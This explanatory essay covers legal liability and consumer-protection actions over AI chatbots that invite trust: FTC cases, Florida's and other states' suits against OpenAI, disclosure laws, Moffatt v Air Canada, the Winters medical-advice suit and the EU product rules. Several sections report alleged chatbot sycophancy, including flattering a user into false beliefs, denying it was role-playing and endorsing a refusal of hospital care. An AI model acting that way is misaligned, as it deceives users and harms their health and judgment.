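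DoNotPay's slogan and Altman's comparison both use the standing of a human expert to promote a product, but OpenAI had tested its model against professionals and published the result. An FTC case against OpenAI would have to show that Altman's claim went further than the evidence, which is harder than showing that there was none.

The FTC has continued to pursue companies over measurable claims under its new leadership. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the tool was only 53% accurate on general writing, barely better than chance. But in December 2025 it set aside one of the Operation AI Comply orders, against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The agency had thus grown more reluctant to restrict a tool because of how people might misuse it.

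The FTC may now be turning to the largest developers. According to a headline in International Business Times' *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits From Multiple States Over Claims ChatGPT Harms Children* (2026), the agency subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in a consumer-protection investigation prompted by AI safety incidents. A subpoena demands information but does not accuse the recipient of wrongdoing.

### Florida's case against OpenAI

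On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also sued Sam Altman personally. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) relies mainly on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. Florida's test for deception resembles the federal one and covers claims, omissions and practices that are likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to their detriment.

Florida alleges that OpenAI deceived consumers about ChatGPT in several ways:

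- It assured the public that ChatGPT was safe, although it knew that ChatGPT often gave false or dangerous information.
- It presented ChatGPT as able to carry out complex tasks, despite knowing about its errors.
- It gave ChatGPT human characteristics through first-person pronouns and emotional language.
- It claimed to test its models adequately while cutting tests short.
- It failed to warn people of the dangers.

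The second allegation is the most relevant to deference. Florida points to one advertising campaign in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm, including by diagnosing crop problems, and another in which it helps a family tamale business with pricing, computer code, faulty machinery and staff. Florida also cites social media posts about healthcare and Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". It alleges that the advertisements do not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong.

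That omission is not obviously deceptive. An advertisement for a satnav doesn't have to mention wrong turns, and by 2026 many people had heard that chatbots make things up. Florida's argument is stronger for tasks where a mistake is harmful and hard to notice, such as choosing a treatment. A viewer who knows that chatbots sometimes make mistakes may still conclude from the advertisement that they rarely make them at that task.

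In its press release, *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI*, the state also accuses OpenAI of playing down dangerous errors. OpenAI can respond that its GPT-5 announcement disclosed how often the model deceived users and said that more work remained. But under the net-impression test, that disclosure does little to correct the impression of someone who has seen only the farm advertisement.

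### How well Florida's evidence fits its claims

Some of Florida's evidence is weaker than its complaint implies. The complaint cites an international study led by public broadcasters to claim that chatbots made errors and misrepresented the news in response to about 45% of questions about world events. That figure covers several chatbots and counts answers with any significant problem, including poor sourcing, so it is not ChatGPT's rate of factual error. Florida also quotes OpenAI's claim that its ChatGPT agent "notably surpasses human performance" on data science tasks. The law handles precise claims like this best, but Florida responds with examples from news, law and tax rather than a data analysis test that contradicts the claim.

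The Florida Attorney General's complaint also misdescribes Bean and colleagues' medical study, saying that AI misdiagnoses lay people as often as they misdiagnose themselves. In the study, the models usually named a relevant condition when they worked alone, and much of the trouble arose in conversation with users. Correcting this may not help OpenAI much, because an advertisement that shows someone getting good health advice promises customers a result they can get only through conversation. The complaint cites an example from the study in which two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was told to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room.

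Florida's examples of lawyers who cited fictitious cases could count against the state, because the deception test protects consumers who act reasonably. Courts fined a lawyer in California $10,000, one in New York $5,000 and one in Florida $1,000 after ChatGPT invented authorities for them. The lawyers clearly relied too much on ChatGPT, and the judges punished them because a reasonable lawyer checks citations. Ordinary users, however, have no such professional duty and fewer means of checking.

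Florida alleges that OpenAI moved up GPT-4o's 2024 launch to beat Google and squeezed months of safety testing into one week. Company records and witnesses could confirm or refute this. If it is true, the question would be whether OpenAI's public statements about safety led consumers to expect more thorough testing.

### When a persona counts as a claim

Florida's most novel argument is that a chatbot's manner can itself be a false statement. The state alleges that ChatGPT's first-person pronouns and displays of emotion encourage users to think of it as a "you" rather than an "it". This, the state says, leads them to share more personal information, talk for longer and pay for more expensive subscriptions. Florida adds that even users who know ChatGPT is a machine may believe it is aware.

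A chatbot's persona can mislead. A claim that a chatbot has a medical degree is false whether it appears in an advertisement or comes from the chatbot. "I found three articles" is different because most adults understand "I" as a convention. However, survey estimates vary on how many people think such chatbots are conscious. The argument that a persona is deceptive may be stronger when marketing targets children, as Florida says OpenAI's does, because a court could then consider what a reasonable child would understand.

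Florida also has to show that the impression matters. In the six-country experiment, a human-like design made people send the chatbot more messages but did not make them entrust it with more money. This result fits the allegation about longer conversations better than the idea that a human manner makes people believe what they read.

Florida's complaint covers ChatGPT's tendency to agree with users, which is the more dangerous part of its persona. It cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". The ratio alone doesn't prove sycophancy, because "yes" may often have been the right answer. The case of Allan Brooks, a Canadian user, is stronger evidence. According to the complaint, ChatGPT convinced him that he had made a mathematical discovery that could break modern cryptography. When he asked whether it was only role-playing,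 it said it was not. A former OpenAI safety researcher later found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

Brooks had doubts and tried to check them by asking the same chatbot. A notice to "check important info" does not help someone who thinks that asking the chatbot again is a check. Florida's case is difficult because OpenAI never advertised ChatGPT as flattering its users, so the state must argue that constant agreement misrepresents how good the user's ideas are.

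Florida therefore also accuses OpenAI of unfairness, which does not require a misleading claim. Gillis and colleagues explain that a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The footer could help OpenAI more here, because the company could argue that users who ignored an invitation to check could have avoided the harm. Florida contends that people cannot avoid dangers that OpenAI does not tell them about. The experiments on disclaimers also matter here, since a chance to check offers limited protection if few people take it.

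### A request to stop ChatGPT saying "I"

After Florida sued OpenAI (PBS, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*), the two sides first disputed which court should hear the case. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI tried to keep it away from a state jury. In September 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to state court, holding that the federal court had no jurisdiction over state consumer-protection claims, even though some of them rest on violations of a federal law (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). The ruling did not address whether OpenAI had deceived anyone.

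On 28 September, Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continues. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, reported that the state wants the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy. The motion also targets ChatGPT's use of first-person language and the way it prolongs conversations. Other requests go beyond marketing, including a ban on developing new models without independent safeguards and a bar on use by minors in Florida.

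*Believing Anthropomorphism* found that a similar change to the opening phrase of each answer had no overall effect on how people judged the answers. Removing "I" throughout a long, emotional conversation might have more effect, but this evidence gives little reason to expect that it would lead people to check more answers. An order against unsupported accuracy claims would address deference more directly.

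Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026), a page that tracks the case, lists the motion as "under deliberation". If Florida wins, the law allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. A violation is wilful if the company knew, or should have known, that its conduct was deceptive or unfair.

### Eight more states and California

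On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to build trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. This argument is closer to the experimental findings than the dispute over "I" is, since people trusted a chatbot more when it took their side.

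The states emphasise different things. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT pretends to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on vulnerable people (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*), and that OpenAI fails to give proper warnings (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana allege misleading statements about ChatGPT's safety (Opsahl, 2026). Arizona's announcement, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*, makes the same accusation. The state also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from sharing it with their parents.

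Safety claims fit the deception test more easily than a compassionate tone does. If a company tells parents that its product is safe for teenagers, the claim clearly matters to their choice, and a court can compare it with what the company knew. But "safe" is vague. Parents could take it to mean that the product has safeguards, that it rarely causes harm, or that it never does, and disproving each of these requires different evidence.

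OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT and that "no system can be perfect". It pointed to parental controls, break reminders and a version for teenagers that it had introduced in August. It also told Levy that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on it. A small group could still use it much more heavily, and they may be most at risk. OpenAI's replies deal mainly with children and leave open whether it misled adults about the quality of ChatGPT's answers.

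The eight states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). OpenAI said it would work with states on policies that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company". This position has merit because other chatbots are also warm and fallible. A judgment against OpenAI would not bind their makers, though it could lead them to change their advertising.

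In November, California's attorney general also sued OpenAI, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). The public nuisance claim does not depend on misleading a consumer, because a public nuisance is a harm to the community as a whole. Like the other state suits, California's is at an early stage, and its accusations are unproven.

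Most of these suits focus on safety, especially for children. A state could win on safety claims without proving anything about an adult who trusts a wrong answer on taxes or voter registration. Florida's allegations about reliability come closest to addressing such everyday errors.

### Laws on how a chatbot presents itself

Deception cases are slow and depend on what a court thinks people understood. Lawmakers have also written specific rules about how chatbots present themselves.

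California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. This definition may include some general assistants, but it excludes bots that only provide customer service. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must clearly disclose that it is an AI. The operator must also remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

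A second California law, AB 489, bars companies from using terms in an AI's advertising or replies that falsely imply that a licensed health professional is giving the advice. An app could not pass off its chatbot as a human pharmacist, for example. The law is useful because a regulator can check for a forbidden term without proving how many people believed it. But it probably doesn't cover a chatbot that merely writes like an expert, although style alone suggested a health expert to most people in the coffee study.

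From 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems so that people who interact directly with them know they are dealing with an AI. The duty does not apply where this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, so it may change little for a product as familiar as ChatGPT.

The EU's older Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is more relevant to accuracy claims. It treats a practice as misleading if the overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer and change their decision about a product, even if every stated fact is correct. This is close to the American idea of net impression. The directive also allows obvious exaggeration, as American law allows puffery. It applies more naturally to a decision to subscribe to a chatbot than to a decision to believe one of its answers, although advertising that exaggerates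 the chatbot's accuracy could influence both.

Draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 would require more active reminders from AI services that imitate human personality and offer emotional interaction. Providers would have to tell users clearly that they are dealing with an AI, remind them again when they show signs of dependence, and suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. A reminder that responds to behaviour may hold attention better than a permanent footer, though users could get used to it too.

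### What "this is an AI" leaves out

Disclosure prevents people from believing that a chatbot is a person. Someone who thinks a doctor is typing may assume that the doctor is licensed and accountable for bad advice. But most ChatGPT users already know they are talking to a machine, and knowing this does not stop them from deferring to it. People in the country-population quiz believed their advice came from ChatGPT and still followed it in most disagreements.

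Labeling a reply as AI-generated can reduce users' trust in it without reducing its influence on them, as Cheng and colleagues found with flattering replies. The label, like a standing disclaimer, is the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

The label also does not show differences between products. ChatGPT made far fewer errors than Claude in the test before the US midterms, but both companies could truthfully disclose "this is an AI", and a voter would not learn from that which chatbot to check more carefully.

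## Who is liable when a user relies on a wrong answer

A state can act against deceptive advertising without identifying anyone the ads harmed. But a person who lost money or fell ill after following a chatbot's answer usually has to bring a private claim, and must prove that the company's conduct caused the harm.

Suppose a pharmacy chain calls the chatbot in its app "your personal pharmacist". A customer asks it whether she can take a new painkiller with her blood thinner. It says yes, and she ends up in hospital with internal bleeding. She has three main ways to sue, though the details vary by country and US state.

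### Bad advice, a bad product or a missing warning

In a claim for negligent misstatement, the answer is treated as advice, and the customer must prove that the company owed her a duty to take care over what it told her, that it carelessly gave her a false answer, that she reasonably relied on it, and that she suffered a loss as a result. Calling the chatbot a "pharmacist" helps her prove both duty and reliance, because the name encourages her to trust what it says about medicines. If there was a disclaimer, the company can argue that it never accepted responsibility for the answer or that she should have checked it.

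Deferring to an adviser can be reasonable in law. Few people check what a pharmacist tells them, and no court would expect them to. A company that persuades the public to trust its chatbot as they would a pharmacist therefore makes it easier for customers to show that they relied on it reasonably.

A product liability claim treats the chatbot as a defective product. Under strict liability, the customer must prove that the product was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that the company was careless. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the risks of the design outweigh its benefits. Marketing matters mainly to the first test because it shapes what people expect. A persona matters to both because it shapes expectations and is also a part of the design that the company could have made differently.

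The third claim, failure to warn, concerns dangers that the company knew or should have known about. The company will point to its footer, and the customer will reply that "can make mistakes" didn't warn her about bleeding. She also has to show that a better warning would have prevented the injury. The experiments on standing disclaimers could help either side, because they suggest that a footer is a poor warning but also that a bigger one might not have stopped her from relying on the answer. She would do better to argue that the answer itself should have included a specific warning.

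### A bank reference "without responsibility"

The classic case on disclaimers is *Hedley Byrne v. Heller*, which the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided in 1963. Hedley Byrne, an advertising agency, was about to place orders for a client, Easipower, and would have to pay for them if Easipower didn't. It asked, through its own bank, whether Easipower was creditworthy. Heller, Easipower's bank, replied that the company was good for its ordinary business, but gave the reference "without responsibility". Easipower collapsed and the agency lost about £17,000.

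In Hedley Byrne v Heller, the judges accepted for the first time that someone who gives careless advice can owe a duty to a person who loses money by relying on it, even without a contract between them. The duty arises when the adviser takes on responsibility for the advice. Heller, the bank that gave the advice, had expressly refused that responsibility, so the advertising agency that relied on it lost the case.

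An AI company's footer is only partly like Heller's disclaimer, so it may not protect the company in the same way. Heller attached its disclaimer to one particular reference, in an exchange between businesses, and stated plainly who would bear the loss. "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warns users of errors without specifying who pays for them. The terms of use may specify this, but users are less likely to have read them than the agency was to have read a short letter.

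Disclaimers have also become harder to enforce under British law since then. In *Smith v. Eric S. Bush* (1989), a surveyor valued a modest house for a mortgage lender and missed an unsupported chimney, which later fell through the roof. The buyer had relied on his report, which disclaimed responsibility to her. The House of Lords held that the disclaimer was unreasonable under a 1977 statute, partly because the surveyor knew that ordinary buyers relied on such reports and could rarely afford their own. A consumer who pays for a chatbot that its maker promotes for health questions looks more like the house buyer than the advertising agency.

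### The airline's chatbot and the radio host

Two decisions about chatbots seem to conflict. The first, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, was a small claim in British Columbia. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada did not give the discount retroactively and refused his claim, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026).

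Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal in February 2024, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was on another page of its site, which the chatbot had linked to. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should trust that page more than the chatbot, or check one part of a company's website against another. He found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, the Canadian name for negligent misstatement, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

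The second decision, *Walters v. OpenAI*, came from a county court in Georgia in May 2025. Frederick Riehl, a journalist who covered gun rights, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. ChatGPT wrote that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The real lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters, and he sued OpenAI for defamation.

Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on several independent grounds. One was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had warned him that it could not open the link he gave it, and OpenAI warned of errors in its terms and interface. Riehl also had material about the real lawsuit and knew from experience that ChatGPT could invent things. He soon established that the accusation was false and never published it.

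Cason also found that Walters had not proved negligence, and that as a public figure he had not met the stricter standard of showing that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. He had not shown any recoverable loss either. The warnings helped OpenAI, but it might well have won on these other findings alone.

The different outcomes make sense given what each company knew about the subject and whether anyone relied on the answer. Air Canada's chatbot answered a customer's question about the airline's own fares, which customers naturally expect the airline to get right. Moffatt believed the answer and spent money because of it. In the OpenAI case, ChatGPT answered a journalist, Riehl, about a lawsuit that didn't involve OpenAI and that the company had no special knowledge of. Riehl did not believe the answer, and Walters, who brought the case, had never asked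 ChatGPT anything.

Defamation law protects the person a statement is about, so *Walters* does not decide what OpenAI owes a user who believes ChatGPT and is harmed. *Moffatt* doesn't make companies liable for every wrong answer. Neither decision binds other courts, since *Moffatt* came from the Civil Resolution Tribunal and *Walters* from a county trial judge in Georgia. A footer warning might have given Air Canada a better argument, but Rivers's reasoning would still have been a problem for it, because a general warning doesn't tell customers which part of the site to believe.

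### The pastor in the recliner

The suits over ChatGPT's medical advice bear more directly on deference, because the plaintiffs say they acted on what it told them. In July 2026 Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco. According to Futurism, as cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice*, his was the first known suit to argue that a general-purpose chatbot should be liable for bad medical advice. The family of a man who died of an overdose had already sued in May over ChatGPT's advice about drugs, so whether Winters's suit was first depends on whether that advice counts as medical.

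Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) gives Winters's side in detail. He began using GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's main model, in June 2024 for questions about geography, politics and the Bible. When he asked in October why his thigh went numb, ChatGPT listed possible causes and advised him to consult a healthcare provider. By the following spring, it was giving him supplement doses and offering to refine his treatment. His lawyers include a graph to show that ChatGPT referred him to healthcare providers less often as he used it more.

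In June 2025 Winters became so dizzy during a sermon that he had to stop. ChatGPT attributed his symptoms to dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and told him that he was already doing "90%" of what a specialist clinic would recommend. He spent most of the next five weeks in a recliner. ChatGPT suggested that his condition would count as serious only after another eight to ten episodes. On 13 July he nearly died of a pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block arteries in the lungs. His doctors thought his immobility had probably caused it.

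Winters makes eight claims, including defective design, failure to warn and breaches of California's consumer-protection law, but none for negligent misstatement, perhaps because a product claim doesn't require him to prove that OpenAI took on an adviser's duty towards him. The persona is still central to his case. His lawyers argue that assurances such as "I'm here to help" and "I've got your back" prepared him to accept advice on faith, as if it came from a doctor or a loved one. They also allege that ChatGPT drew on its memory of earlier chats to answer medical questions in the language of a preacher, and described one set of exercises as "a form of worship".

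This allegation about persona is more specific than Florida's complaint about the word "I". A sermon tailored to a pastor could well persuade him more than a first name or an emoji would. But no experiment described so far tested the effect of months of religious encouragement, and ChatGPT's agreement may have mattered more than its style. When Winters wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy not to go to hospital, ChatGPT called his choice "incredibly brave".

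On failure to warn, the lawyers dismiss OpenAI's footer as a "small, meager label". They argue that the company should have disclosed how inaccurate its medical advice was and warned people not to use it in place of professional care. The October reply about Winters's thigh strengthens this argument, because it shows that ChatGPT could put a referral in the answer itself. But OpenAI can argue that the same reply gave him the warning he says he should have had.

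### What OpenAI can say in reply

OpenAI told Futurism that "ChatGPT is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care. It added that explaining people's medical decisions by chatbots alone oversimplifies the issue. The first point doesn't answer the allegation that ChatGPT behaved like a doctor. Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care* quotes Matthew Bergman, one of Winters's lawyers, as saying that ChatGPT acted like a medical authority "while having none of the responsibility".

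The second point is stronger. Paramedics examined Winters after the sermon and told him he seemed stable. People around him urged him to see a doctor, and his wife is a registered nurse. His doctors also thought smaller clots might have caused the earlier dizziness, so his illness may have begun before ChatGPT told him to stay in the recliner. He could still argue that its advice delayed a diagnosis and made the clots worse.

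California law lets a jury divide fault between the parties. If it put a user's losses at $1 million and held him 30% responsible because he ignored warnings, he would receive $700,000. Ignoring the warnings would reduce his damages but not necessarily defeat his claim.

OpenAI could also argue that Winters misused the product. According to his lawyers, the company changed its policies to forbid people from using ChatGPT for personalised medical advice without a licensed professional, but only in October 2025, three months after the embolism. A company also generally has to allow for misuse it can foresee, and so many people ask ChatGPT about health that OpenAI would struggle to argue that this use was unforeseeable.

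Winters also argues that OpenAI broke two California laws, and that a court should therefore presume it was careless. One bans practising medicine without a licence. That law was in force throughout, but a court would have to decide whether a company practises medicine when its software answers a question. The other, AB 489, bans AI products from posing as licensed health professionals. Its timing is a problem for his claim, because it took effect only in January 2026, almost six months after his embolism.

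The complaint is also carelessly drafted in places. It describes what a consumer would expect from a chatbot during a "mental health crisis", although the plaintiff's illness was physical, and it seeks damages under statutes that govern the claims of people who have died. His lawyers may be able to correct these errors, but they will have to show what an ordinary person expects of a chatbot when asking about dizziness.

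Winters wants OpenAI to suspend ChatGPT Health until independent auditors find it safe. His lawyers cite a study in which ChatGPT Health missed more than half of high-risk emergencies. The study used written cases, and OpenAI launched the product after his embolism, so the study is better evidence for an audit than for what went wrong in 2025. He also wants ChatGPT to refuse all questions about diagnosis and treatment. That would have protected him, but it would also deny others correct answers, including advice to go to hospital.

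### More suits over medical advice

In another case, David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington state, sued OpenAI under California law in October 2026. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reported that ChatGPT allegedly helped him choose medications, gave him doses and reassured him when he went against his doctor. He says he was hospitalized for mental health problems soon after he began consulting it.

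Later that month, the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in a California state court. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Like Winters, they accuse ChatGPT of effectively practising medicine without a licence. That accusation is easier to understand here than it would be for general health information, because a schedule for one patient's medicine is closer to a prescription.

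In the overdose case, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* reports that OpenAI said the conversations happened on an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. Withdrawing a model protects future users but does not remove liability for earlier harm.

These allegations remain unproven. San Francisco Superior Court has been handling a group of similar suits against OpenAI together since February 2026, according to Tech Justice Law. When Winters sued, courts had not settled whether a chatbot like ChatGPT is a defective product, a negligent adviser or a tool that people misuse.

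### Whether an answer is a product

Strict liability covers products, and American courts have been reluctant to treat words as products. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate poisonous mushrooms after consulting a mushroom encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product, so the publisher was not strictly liable. The court distinguished the book from aviation charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. It suggested that software which fails to do its job might also be a product.

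A chatbot resembles both. Like the book, it produces text that a reader can question, but people also use it as a tool for a particular decision, and the company designs the system that produces every answer. Lawyers can avoid part of the problem by challenging the design instead of the words. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of a family's claims over a teenager's suicide to proceed against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots. She allowed product claims about the app's design, as distinct from the ideas it expressed. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported that she also rejected the company's argument that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's output.

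Under this approach, an injured user may find it easier to sue over the chatbot's persona than over the wrong answer, even though the answer caused the harm. A company's choice to make a chatbot flattering, or to have it remember a user's faith, is clearly a matter of design, while a false statement about blood clots looks more like content.

### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, settles part of this question by expressly counting software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under the previous directive, from 1985.

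Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's presentation and characteristics (such as its labelling, design and instructions), its reasonably foreseeable use, and the needs of the people it is for. A chatbot that its maker presents as a health adviser may therefore have to be safer than one presented as a writing aid, even if both run on the same model.

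Disclaimers protect companies less under these rules. Under the directive's introductory text, a warning is not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe, and Article 15 stops companies from using a contract to exclude their liability to an injured person. Instructions still affect how much safety people may expect, and a court can reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault. A court would treat a warning such as "Don't rely on Copilot for important advice" as one circumstance among many.

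The directive may not apply to many wrong answers because it covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data, but not purely financial loss. Moffatt could not have used it to recover his fare. The European Commission had proposed a separate law to make it easier to prove negligence by AI companies, but abandoned it in 2025. People who lose only money must still rely mainly on national law.

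The introductory text also states that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice applied the same idea to an Austrian newspaper that had recommended a poultice of grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The article told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the error did not make the newspaper a defective product.

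OpenAI could compare a wrong medical answer to the horseradish column. An injured user would reply that a newspaper only carries the columnist's advice, whereas a chatbot's software produces the answer itself, so a dangerous answer is a malfunction. The user's argument seems better, because chatbots do most of their harm through words, and the directive would offer little protection against them if it excluded every harmful answer. Until the Court of Justice rules on the point, however, companies can argue that the directive doesn't cover such answers.

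### The company that built the model and the company that used it

OpenAI both makes the model behind ChatGPT and offers the chatbot to the public. The pharmacy chain in the earlier example would probably have licensed its model from a company such as OpenAI or Google and added the "personal pharmacist" itself.

The pharmacy is the obvious defendant in a claim for negligent misstatement. It addressed the customer, chose the chatbot's title and had the kind of relationship with her that Air Canada had with Moffatt. The model's maker never promised her a pharmacist and may not have known that the app existed. A business is also usually the only party that knows its own policies, and a model maker couldn't be expected to know Air Canada's refund rules unless the airline supplied them.

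Product liability can extend beyond the pharmacy to the company that made the model. If the model gives dangerous answers about blood thinners in every app that uses it, the fault probably lies in the model, and the customer may have a claim against its maker. If the model would have urged caution but the pharmacy instructed it to sound certain, the pharmacy's design is the more likely cause. Both companies can contribute to a persona, since the maker may have trained the model to be warm and agreeable before the pharmacy gave it a title.

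The EU directive treats a business that markets a product under its own name as a manufacturer, even if another company made it. The pharmacy could therefore be liable for the whole app, and the model's maker for a defective component. If both are liable for the same injury, the customer can recover the full amount from either. The two companies can divide the cost by contract, but their contract cannot take away her claim.

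## What companies owe the users whose trust they invite

A customer of a pharmacy's "personal pharmacist" chatbot can sue if its answer about a painkiller puts her in hospital. If a nurse stops her from taking the drug, she has no injury and probably no claim. But the pharmacy behaved the same way in both cases, so if it wronged her, it did so in how it won her trust, before any harm occurred.

### The argument and its moral principle

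The case for a duty to such customers has five premises:

1. The company knowingly leads users to expect reliable answers.
2. It knows more than they do about how often, and on which subjects, the answers are wrong.
3. Users cannot cheaply check the answers.
4. A general notice that answers may be wrong does not correct the expectation.
5. Anyone who knowingly leads others to expect something, and can foresee that they will lose significantly if it proves false, must take care that it is true and must prevent or repair the losses.

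If all five premises are true, the company must take care over what it leads users to expect, and must prevent or repair the losses that result when it misleads them. The first four premises depend on evidence and may hold for some products but not others, while the fifth is a moral principle.

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon defends something close to that principle in chapter 7 of *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. He uses this test to explain why people should keep promises, and arrives at three principles that apply here:

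- **Due care:** take care not to lead people to form reasonable but false expectations about what you will do, when you have good reason to think that relying on them would cost those people a significant loss.
- **Loss prevention:** if you have led someone to such an expectation, on purpose or through carelessness, take reasonable steps to prevent the loss.
- **Fidelity:** if you have deliberately assured someone that you will do something, knowing that they want the assurance, and you both understand this, then do it unless they release you or you have a special justification.

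Suppose you tell a neighbour that you are driving to town on Friday, knowing that she will cancel her taxi as a result. Due care requires you to be fairly sure of your plans before you tell her. If your plans change, loss prevention requires you to tell her in time to rebook, or perhaps to pay for a late taxi. If you assured her that you would take her, fidelity requires you to drive her even if you could warn her in time.

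Due care applies most directly to advertising and product titles, and loss prevention to faults a company discovers later. Fidelity is less relevant because companies don't assure users that every answer will be right, but it would apply to a promise that pharmacists check every answer.

Scanlon's principles concern what a person will do, whereas a wrong answer about a painkiller misstates a fact about the world. The principles still fit fairly well, because the customer also expects the company to supply answers of a pharmacist's standard. The words "reasonable" and "significant" limit the duty, so a company owes little to someone who expects a chatbot never to be wrong, or to someone whose only loss is a pub quiz.

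### Whether a machine can invite trust

In "Trust and Antitrust" (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust, which she took to mean depending on another person's goodwill, from mere reliance. Her example of reliance was Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who could tell the time by his regular habits. If he had slept in one day, she wrote, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them.

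Katherine Hawley's "Trust, Distrust and Commitment" (2014) bases trust on commitment rather than goodwill. On her account, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it, and to rely on them to meet it. If a colleague always brings too much lunch and you get used to eating the leftovers, you can't complain when she finishes her food, because she never committed to feeding you.

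Whether trust means relying on goodwill or on commitments, someone who trusts a chatbot itself may be mistaken about what it is, because it may have neither. But the company that sells it can make commitments, including through a machine. When a loudspeaker plays a recorded announcement that the train will stop at Oxford, it is the railway that has made the commitment.

The comparison is less exact for a chatbot, because someone at the railway chose the announcement's words, while nobody at OpenAI wrote "I've got your back" to Scott Winters. But a company chooses the role, training and tone that make such sentences likely, so it is fair to treat the general invitation to trust as the company's own. A particular false answer is usually a failure to live up to that invitation rather than a separate broken promise.

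The role a company gives its chatbot matters because people attach different duties to different relationships. *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms* (Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues, 2025) calls these expectations "relational norms". They include how much care one party owes the other and which of them is in charge. We expect an assistant to follow instructions and a friend to care how we are. A company that calls its product a companion encourages users to expect that care from it, but Reinecke and colleagues call for research into how far people apply such norms to machines.

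Baier also proposed a test of whether a trust relationship is decent, which is roughly that the trust should survive both sides knowing what it rests on. A pharmacist's customers, for example, can learn about her training and trust her more. Users' trust in some chatbots may well fail this test. The people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments who called a flattering chatbot "objective" might well have trusted it less if they had known that it would take their side.

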